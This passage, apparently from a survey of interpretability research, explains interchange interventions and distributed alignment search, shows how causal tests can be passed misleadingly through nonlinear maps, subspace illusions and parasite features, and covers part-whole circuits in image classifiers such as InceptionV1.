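5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Use gradient descent to adjust $R$ so that the difference shrinks, and repeat with other pairs.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

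$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big)$$

where $P$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. Only the rotation changes.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network they had trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with the tree algorithm that had an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons found no alignment better than 0.60. The best DAS score for the same hypothesis was 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Presumably the network had largely combined the two comparisons by then. These scores were measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

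They also tested rival hypotheses. An algorithm that keeps only the identity of the first object until the last step would solve the task just as well, but its IIA never rose above 0.55. They then tried to find the first object's identity within the directions that carried "left pair matches", and did no better than chance. So the network seems to have kept the relation between the objects but not their identities, as expected if it uses an abstract variable.

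The same check gave a different result for language. The researchers used BERT, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a kind of car. Negation reverses the direction, so not playing sitars doesn't entail not playing instruments. DAS found an alignment in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word entails the other. But when the researchers searched those directions for the identity of a word, the IIA was 0.97 to 0.98. The directions largely recorded the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a higher-level description fits the network's behaviour under these swaps, but the network may not have computed the higher-level variable by that layer.

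### From BERT to Alpaca

The first applications, before DAS, swapped whole activation vectors. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) tested the same one-word task at 36 locations in BERT and chose the most promising one. The aim was to find groups of examples in which every swap agreed with the algorithm, and the largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Requiring every swap to agree is strict, since one failed swap excludes an example from a group, but it makes the result within each group easy to interpret.

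"Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" (2021) tests networks on sentences with several quantifiers. For example, its dataset labels "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread" a contradiction. The proposed algorithm is a tree that works out how matching phrases relate, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and combines these relations step by step until it reaches the whole sentence. BERT got about 90% of the test examples right, and the swaps showed that it represented some of the relations between phrases, while a simpler network showed none of this structure.

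*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposed teaching BERT the missing parts by training it on the swaps. In the addition example, this would mean training the network to answer 14 when it receives [1, 3, 5] and L3 holds the activation from [4, 5, 6]. This training changes the network so that it carries out the algorithm, whereas DAS searches an unchanged network for an algorithm it already carries out.

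In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it two prices and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount lay between the prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, so researchers no longer have to try different sizes.

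One hypothesis was that Alpaca checks separately whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. Suppose the base input has an amount of $2 and limits of $3 and $8, and the source input has an amount of $9 and limits of $1 and $5. The answer to both is no, but the base amount fails only the lower check, which the source amount passes. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's lower-check result with the source's should change the base's answer to yes.

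| Hypothesis about what Alpaca computes | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both checks, lower and upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two prices as a single range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The top two hypotheses are compatible, because the first leaves out one of the checks in the second. The bottom two did much worse than their raw scores suggest, because a score of 0.72 covers only about half the distance from the random baseline of 0.60 to Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. That accuracy is a rough ceiling on the scores, since the algorithm always gives the right answer and Alpaca doesn't. Scores can exceed it, though, because a swap occasionally puts the model in a state where it does better than usual.

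The alignments also worked outside the setting in which Wu and colleagues found them. A rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, with an IIA of about 0.95. When the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the IIA was still 0.83. An alignment learned on a randomly initialised model reached an IIA as high as 0.69 but dropped to zero on these tests. These results make it much more likely that Alpaca really uses the checks to do the task. But the task is simple, and Alpaca is now an old and small model.

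### What a partial score means

A hypothesis with an IIA of 100% correctly describes some causal structure in the network on the tested inputs, although other descriptions may be correct too. A low score doesn't prove that the structure is absent. As Wu and colleagues point out, the network could store the variable in a nonlinear way that a rotation can't separate, or use an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

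Intermediate scores are the hardest to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a hypothesis with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or could be completely misleading. An average over all swaps can't answer this, because it doesn't show whether the failures are scattered at random or concentrated on certain inputs.

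They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, the same task as in the Stanford example, but the result was much less clear-cut. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers did better than hypotheses about other partial sums, but was never fully accurate. At any middle layer, the model may have added two of the numbers for some inputs and not for others, so it apparently doesn't move from one addition to the next at a single layer.

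Their solution is to assign different inputs to different algorithms. Any input that none of these algorithms explains goes to a trivial one, which specifies only that the model computes the total, not how. The trivial algorithm had a perfect IIA at every layer but explains nothing, so researchers have to report both the IIA and how many inputs they assigned to the trivial algorithm. In a second task, on Boolean logic, a single algorithm covered at most half of the 64 inputs with a perfect IIA, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. This is a real improvement, but an explanation that can switch algorithms between inputs is also more flexible, and it would be more convincing if a simple rule determined when to switch.

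In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such rules by linking two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then searching for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In one test, they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where each letter is true half the time. At one location in layer 7, the hypothesis that the activations carried the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The search separated inputs where "$p$ and $q$" was true from those where it was false. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them, because the activations carried only $r$.

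A short calculation shows how this partial hypothesis could score so well. Suppose the swap transfers only $r$. If $r$ is true in the source, which happens half the time, the answer after the swap and the source's answer are both true, so the test counts a success. If $r$ is false in the source, the swap succeeds only when "$p$ and $q$" has the same value in both inputs. Since "$p$ and $q$" is true a quarter of the time, the values match with probability $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$. The expected IIA is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.81$, close to the observed score. In this case, an IIA near 80% reflects a location that carried only one part of the answer.

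Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure on "$p$ and $q$" and recovered the whole tree. They could distinguish this tree from that of "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)", a formula that always gives the same answers as the original.

They applied the same method to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The model read ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer using the statement's position in the list. Overall, only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, but swaps had an IIA of 90% when both questions were about the first three statements or the last one. The model seems to use position near the ends of the list and something else in the middle, either instead of position or in addition to it.

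A high score within a group can still be uninformative. Li and colleagues also looked in Llama 3.1 8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was around 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities and for swaps between two Spanish-speaking ones. Those swaps should not change the answer, so activations that carried no information about language would pass this test too. The low score for swaps between cities with different languages is much better evidence about what the alignment had found.

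### Swaps without a full algorithm

All these methods need an algorithm to provide the expected answer for each swap, so they are limited to tasks that researchers already know how to break into steps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA depends only on the algorithm's outputs, so specifying those outputs directly may be enough. A researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and gives a rule for how a swap should change them.

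For example, a multiple-choice question lists four colours with the labels X, C, P and A, and the correct colour is second. The source is another question whose correct option is fourth. If a swap transfers the position of the correct option, the model should answer A instead of C. The researcher doesn't have to know how the model finds the correct option, or even which option is correct, because the method takes the source's position from the model's probabilities. The method then learns a set of directions that produces the expected change, much as DAS does.

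With the same data and amount of training, this method did about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions. It did worse on facts about entities such as cities, where the model's probabilities were more spread out. Its advantage is clearest when the model makes mistakes. In those cases, a test of what the model computes should target the model's own wrong answer rather than the correct one. Muratore and Mathis tested the method on 111 pairs of science questions in which Gemma 2 2B had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, the model gave the source's wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers.

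The results for arithmetic were weaker. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more. No method in the comparison found a carry variable with an IIA above 65%, even at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where random directions scored 26%. The model may compute the carry in a form that these methods miss, or it may add numbers differently.

This approach also tests a narrower claim than the original one. Success shows that a set of directions controls the answer in the expected way, but not how the model computed the variable or which algorithm the variable belongs to. Muratore and Mathis add that other directions might pass the same test, and that a swap can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is supposed to transfer.

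## How a causal test can be passed without the network using the variable

Researchers turned to interchange interventions because probes can find information that a network never uses. A network passes this test if swapping activations between inputs changes its output in the same way that swapping the variable's values would change the algorithm's output. But each swap uses an alignment map, which researchers find by searching for one that produces the expected outputs. If the search is flexible enough, it can find such a map even when the network doesn't use the variable.

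### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. Suppose it allowed any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network would then match any algorithm for the task it performs, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
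2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly satisfies the second one.

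The proof constructs a map that performs the algorithm's computation itself. In the earlier addition example, the algorithm outputs 14 when it runs on [1, 3, 5] with its intermediate sum replaced by the one from [4, 5, 6]. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each input a unique value at every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input.

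When a researcher copies one coordinate from the second run into the first, the result contains the serial numbers of both inputs, which are enough to determine that the algorithm would output 14. No real input produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activations. The proof defines the map so that this mixture, and every other combination, becomes activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's output. The network never has to compute 1 + 3, because the map in effect contains a lookup table of the algorithm's outputs.

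Such a map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. Their main language task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

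The maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models can't do the task. The largest model began to learn it only around step 3,000 of training, and the two smallest never learned it. With rotations, however, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to 100% only once the model had finished training.

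An earlier finding was that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the tree algorithm falls in later layers on the hierarchical equality task. With a nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even in a random network.

The maps did have limits in practice. An algorithm that keeps the first object's identity until the last step never scored far above 50%, the score for guessing. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million scored no higher than 55% even on its own training data, apparently because the map could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one.

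Researchers who allow only rotations may therefore miss variables that a network stores in a nonlinear form, but allowing more complicated maps makes a high score weaker evidence that the network uses the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and it closely resembles the older argument about how powerful a probe should be. Some networks do store variables nonlinearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences, where the direction of a vector records a symbol and its size records the symbol's position. They know of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

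The best reply to the proof is another experiment by Sutter and colleagues. Their main test used names that the map had been trained on. When they tested on entirely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random network. They could still match it to the trained network, perfectly with a nonlinear map and fairly well with a rotation. A lookup table has no entries for new names, so this is what one would expect if the random network's map had memorised its answers and the trained network's map had found real structure in the network. The proof is a serious problem for anyone who uses unrestricted maps without testing them on new inputs, but most published work uses rotations.

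### Subspace illusions

Tests that use rotations can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along a single direction can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the variable.

Suppose a component has two neurons, $x$ and $y$, and later layers read only $y$. The activations $(x, y)$ are (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The value of $x$ differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. Changing $y$ could change the output, but $y$ has the same value on both inputs, so they call its direction dormant.

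Now consider the diagonal direction halfway between the two, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. To copy A's value along $v$ into the run on B, a researcher computes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

The difference in brackets is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activations are (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, and the output changes.

| What the researcher copies from A into B | Activations afterwards | Value that later layers read |
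|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal swap has an effect. Someone who tried only that swap would conclude that this component carries the variable, even though replacing the entire component changes nothing.

This can happen in real transformers because the hidden neurons in a feed-forward block far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they write to, so many patterns of activity across them cancel out and write nothing. Makelov and colleagues argue that an illusory direction probably exists in every feed-forward block that lies between two components that communicate a feature through the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search to find one in the task of naming the right person. It seemed to carry the positions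 of the names, but earlier work had found that its block contributes almost nothing to the task. The same method also found a direction for this information that held up under their other checks of its role. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

The illusion may also explain why a small edit to one layer's weights can change a fact that a model has learned, often even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so the edit can succeed by activating a dormant direction.

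Wu and others point out in a published reply, summarised in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose the two-neuron component instead had activations (1, 1) on input A and (−1, −1) on input B. Half of the diagonal would still be disconnected from later layers, but the diagonal swap would now copy something that the network uses.

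This reply seems right that a disconnected part isn't enough to make a direction illusory. Causal use requires $y$ to vary across real inputs, and it does so only in the second version of the component. One could still argue that the first version stores the variable in two directions whose effects always cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel so exactly.

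### Several matching algorithms and unnatural activations

According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. Researchers call this non-identifiability because the test can't identify a single correct description.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for hierarchical equality that shows how a network can pass a causal test for a variable it doesn't use. The circuit computes two internal values, whether the left pair matches and the final answer, each directly from the four objects. It has no separate value for whether the right pair matches, but the right pair matches exactly when those two values agree. A researcher can therefore relabel the circuit's values as "left pair matches" and "right pair matches", and under these labels the circuit carries out the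 usual tree algorithm. The interventions are awkward, though, because changing only "left pair matches" means fixing the circuit's left-pair value and also replacing the rule that computes the final answer.

More than one algorithm can match the same network in a causal test. This is often harmless, since two matching algorithms may be the same procedure described in more or less detail. It matters when they give different accounts of what the network computes. If both have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as which one better predicts how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

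Swaps can also create activations that no real input produces. In the two-neuron example, real inputs give only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while the diagonal swap gives (0, 1). Sutter and colleagues report that Grant and others (2025) call these divergent representations and divide them into harmless and pernicious ones. A divergence is harmless if it affects only directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it changes the output by putting the network into a state outside its natural range.

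Unnatural activations are a warning sign, but a test that produces them can still be good evidence that the network uses the variable. The Othello edits that created impossible boards are good evidence because the predicted effect was so detailed. A swap that only has to change one word to another could much more easily pass by accident.

### Parasite features

In 2026, Sutter and colleagues described a problem that is harder to dismiss, because it affects fairly simple maps and can persist in tests on new inputs. They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. The model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", so it presumably has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

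We can now add a neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. But an alignment map can use a direction at 45 degrees to both the new neuron and the direction for verb number. If a researcher copies the value along this direction from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", the model shifts towards "are". The subject's gender then appears to control the verb's number, even though the gender neuron has no effect on anything.

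Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines two kinds of direction:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs. Activations along it are above some value $\delta$ for one class of inputs and below $-\delta$ for the other.
- A steering direction controls the output. Pushing the activations along it past a threshold $t$ produces one behaviour, and pushing them past $-t$ produces the opposite one.

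The model may use both directions. For instance, it needs gender to choose between "he" and "she" and number to choose between "is" and "are". This makes parasite features more general than subspace illusions, which require a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

#### Why a linear map can join unrelated directions

When a researcher copies one coordinate from a source input into a base input through a linear map, the activations become

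$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction from which the map reads and $w$ is the direction in which it writes. In a rotation, the two have to be the same. A general linear map requires only that $r^\top w = 1$. If the discriminative direction $d$ and the steering direction $u$ are perpendicular, one can choose $r = d$ and $w = d + \lambda u$, with any number $\lambda$. The swap then reads the difference between the inputs along $d$ and moves the activations along $u$ by $\lambda$ times that amount.

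The move has to be large enough to change the output when the two inputs belong to different classes, and small enough to leave it alone when they belong to the same class. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists if

$$\frac{M + t}{2\delta} < \frac{g}{q}$$

where $M$ is the largest size of any natural activation along $u$, $g$ is the smallest distance between a natural activation and a threshold, and $q$ is the spread of each class along $d$.

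For example, suppose one class lies between 1 and 1.1 along $d$, and the other between −1.1 and −1. Natural activations along $u$ range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the threshold is 1. The left side of the condition is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the right side is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so a suitable map exists. With $\lambda = 1$, a swap between classes moves the activations along $u$ by at least 2, which is enough to pass the threshold from anywhere in the natural range. A swap within a class moves them by at most 0.1, which is too little to reach it. The calculation does not require $d$ and $u$ to be related in the network's own computation.

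Rotations are safer, but a rotation can still pass the test when the network doesn't use the variable. Because a rotation can't amplify the difference, the corresponding theorem requires $\delta$ to be larger than $M + t$. It also requires a limit on the spread within each class. In the example, $\delta$ is 1 and $M + t$ is 1.5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a rotation would pass.

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using maps that rotate the activations and then apply a small linear change to two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number more strongly than plain rotations did. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about equally well, so they may find parasites there too. This parasite wouldn't mislead anyone, because English verbs don't agree with gender, but a parasite that resembles something the model ought to compute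 is more likely to mislead.

#### The carry in two-digit addition

Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but earlier searches with rotations had found no good match for a variable that records the carry. The slightly more flexible map gave a good match at layer 20. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should lower the answer to 81. Swaps with this map usually had the predicted effect, even on sums outside the map's training data.

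Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.1% on average. If the last digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry should do far worse. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have a backup, but the result is not evidence that ordinary addition depends on this subspace.

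They also trained maps that used the presence of a carry to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible way of adding would use the carry to change the answer by 3. Since the method succeeds whether or not the proposed effect makes sense, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry to change the answer by 10.

The geometry also suggests that the model does not use the carry variable. The map picks out a plane, so the researchers could move activations to points all over it and record how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed by 10 only along the other diagonal. When the researchers repeated this for ordinary subject-verb agreement, each group of inputs already lay in the region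 that produced its own output, as one would expect if the model uses the variable.

Llama might still have a carry variable, perhaps in a nonlinear form, but this map probably didn't find it. This is a problem for causal abstraction, because a researcher who looked only at the swaps would have reported that the map succeeded where rotations had failed.

On some tasks, a network that doesn't use the variable should be less likely to pass the test. In the carry case, the swap has to shift every answer the same way, by adding or subtracting 10. In hierarchical equality, the same change to "left pair matches" should turn the answer from false to true for some inputs and from true to false for others, depending on whether the right pair matches. An unrelated steering direction is less likely to produce both effects.

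### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction against the proof about unrestricted maps, which they compare to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that a loose enough definition of computation becomes trivial. They accept that if researchers allow every translation, every network that meets the proof's assumptions counts as implementing every algorithm for its task. They are still inclined to call this implementation, because the translation lets a researcher predict the result of every intervention that the algorithm describes and change one variable without changing the others.

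In their view, though, an algorithm that a network implements in this minimal sense may explain very little. Besides explaining a fixed set of inputs and outputs, researchers usually want to know how the network will behave on new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An alignment that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

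Huang and others, cited by Geiger and colleagues, found that causal variables located with linear maps help predict how models behave on altered versions of a task. One alteration was to give the price in Turkish lira in a question about whether a price lies between two limits. This finding supports the view that some alignments capture more of how the network does the task than others do.

Testing on new inputs works well for detecting lookup tables, but less well for detecting parasite features. Sutter and colleagues made a parasite feature in Llama 3.1 8B that let the subject of a review, entertainment or food, control whether the model called the review positive or negative. They trained the map on words such as "movie" and "meal", and it still worked on new words such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping between the two subjects on the new words made the intended label 37 times more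 likely relative to the other label, on average. The model's directions for subject and sentiment presumably extend to new words, so a parasite feature that connects them does too.

Checking the model's ordinary behaviour would reveal this parasite, because the algorithm implies that food reviews are always negative. The same check would miss the carry, where the algorithm and the model both give the right answers.

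Under the minimal definition, the model with the inert neuron implements an algorithm in which gender controls the verb, even though the neuron's natural variation never affects any output. The word "implement" can be used this way, but then it no longer implies that the network's behaviour depends on the variable.

### Checks on a successful swap

No single check catches all of these problems, so a high IIA is most convincing when it comes with several of them:

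- **Restrict the map.** Rotations are a sensible starting point. If only a more flexible map succeeds, see whether it can also produce effects that make no sense, such as a carry that adds 3.
- **Run the same search on a random network.** A high score there means that the map can supply the answers itself. A low score doesn't rule out a parasite, since training may create the directions that it joins.
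- **Ablate the subspace.** Compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size, and allow for backups. Swapping the whole component can also reveal a dormant direction.
- **Test new inputs.** Change the names, the wording and the format, and include swaps whose correct effect depends on the base input.
- **Examine the geometry.** Real inputs should already lie in the regions that produce their own outputs, and swaps should move them between those regions.

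## Parts and wholes in image networks

An interchange intervention starts from a proposed algorithm, but in image networks researchers can often start from the weights, because a neuron that responds to wheels may connect directly to one that responds to cars. A network has a compositional hierarchy when a later neuron detects a whole object using the outputs of earlier neurons that detect its parts. The car neuron's activation has to depend on the wheel neuron's, so a network doesn't qualify just because one layer encodes wheels and a later layer encodes cars.

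Most of this research uses convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its activations therefore form a map of where its pattern occurs.

### From pictures of layers to labelled neurons

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus traced strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over photographs and found that the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object. The network's classification therefore depended on the object's pixels, but the experiment didn't show which neurons carried the information.

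Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced inspection by eye with a score in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours, about 1,200 concepts in all. For each neuron, they marked the region $M$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this with the outlined region $L$ for each concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

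A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. This loose standard means a neuron labelled "wheel" may respond to many other things. But the labels weren't arbitrary. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one layer, which preserves all the information, the number of concepts with a matching neuron fell by about 80%. Training had aligned many concepts with individual neurons, even though the same information can be encoded without that alignment.

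### A car detector, weight by weight

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, read parts of the hierarchy directly from the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One neuron in a middle-to-late layer responds to cars. Its main inputs include neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. At position $p$, its activation is

$$a_{\text{car}}(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_c(\delta)\, a_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

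where $c$ runs over the neurons in the previous layer, $\delta$ runs over the positions in the grid of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom. For wheels it is the other way round. The weights for car bodies are positive, mostly towards the bottom.

A simplified version shows the effect of these signs. It divides the grid into a top half and a bottom half, limits every weight to 1, 0 or −1, and leaves out $b$. Windows have a weight of 1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, wheels have −1 and 1, and bodies have 0 and 1.

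| Image | Windows | Body | Wheels | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Upside-down car | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Wheels alone, at the bottom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All the parts, spread evenly over both halves | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neuron responds most when the car parts are present and in the right places. If all the weights were positive, a jumble of car parts would activate it as strongly as a car.

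Curve detectors are a lower-level example that researchers have studied more thoroughly. *Curve Detectors* describes ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation. Together they cover every orientation, and brightness, texture and colour have little effect on their responses.

Curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early detector to a later one with the same orientation, and the positive weights form a curve. The later neuron therefore responds when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. For a detector with a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights rotates to match. These grids are slightly idealised, because Olah and colleagues multiplied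 two successive sets of weights together and left out a nonlinear step between them.

If this account is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors without training. *Curve Circuits* (2021) did so by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network's responses to artificial curves of many radii and orientations approximated those of the curve neurons in InceptionV1. This is strong evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves. It doesn't show whether later layers depend on the result, but InceptionV1's weights suggest that they do, because neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors.

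### Removing parts and adding them

Weights show which neurons can affect which others. To measure how much a classifier depends on particular neurons, Bau, Zhu and colleagues ablated them in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and they tested the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. For each kind of scene, they ranked the neurons by how much accuracy dropped when they removed each one.

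For ski resorts, the top four neurons responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. The researchers measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy on all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |

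The network almost completely lost the ability to recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy barely changed. General damage to the network wouldn't be so selective. *What One Neuron Knows* also describes how changing the values of selected neurons can make the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. These results are good evidence that the classifier uses the parts. They don't show that it uses their arrangement, because a network that only added up the evidence for snow, trees and houses would lose the same ability.

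Image generators provide better evidence about arrangement. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied networks that turn random numbers into pictures of churches, kitchens and other scenes. When they switched off a set of neurons associated with trees, the trees disappeared from pictures of churches, and the generator filled in the buildings behind them. The same method mostly removed people and curtains from pictures of conference rooms, but it only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. The generator presumably has other ways to produce tables and chairs, since nearly every conference room contains them.

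They also switched on the door neurons at chosen spots in an image. On a building, this usually produced a door in a size and style that suited the building, but in the sky it usually produced nothing. Later layers must therefore combine the door signal with information about its surroundings, as a hierarchy of parts and wholes requires.

### Neurons that didn't fit

Olah and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which they said had nothing in common. The car detector's signal also spread, in the next layer, across several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They took this as an example of superposition, with cars and dogs sharing neurons.

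Cammarata, one of the original researchers, rejected both interpretations in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay's working hypothesis is that individual neurons are understandable and that the classic evidence against this was misread.

Under the new interpretation, neuron 4e:55 responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), foxes' faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it. The earlier mistake came partly from feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images contained so many cats and dogs that the process tended to add whiskers and fur, which made a shape detector look like an animal detector.

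A V shape plausibly explains why the neuron responds to faces and the fronts of cars, but it is a less obvious explanation for cat legs. Drawings could settle whether the neuron detects this shape, because it should then respond to a plain V without fur or metal but not to a cat with a rounded outline.

The 2020 account proposed that a car signal was hidden among dog neurons. If so, some later neuron would have to read that combination back out, but Cammarata found none that did. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the supposed dog neurons instead detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Both cars and dogs can fit this description, and later layers send the signal on to separate circuits for each. The combination did contain information about cars, but the network apparently didn't use it in the way the 2020 account proposed.

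#### Larger and smaller networks

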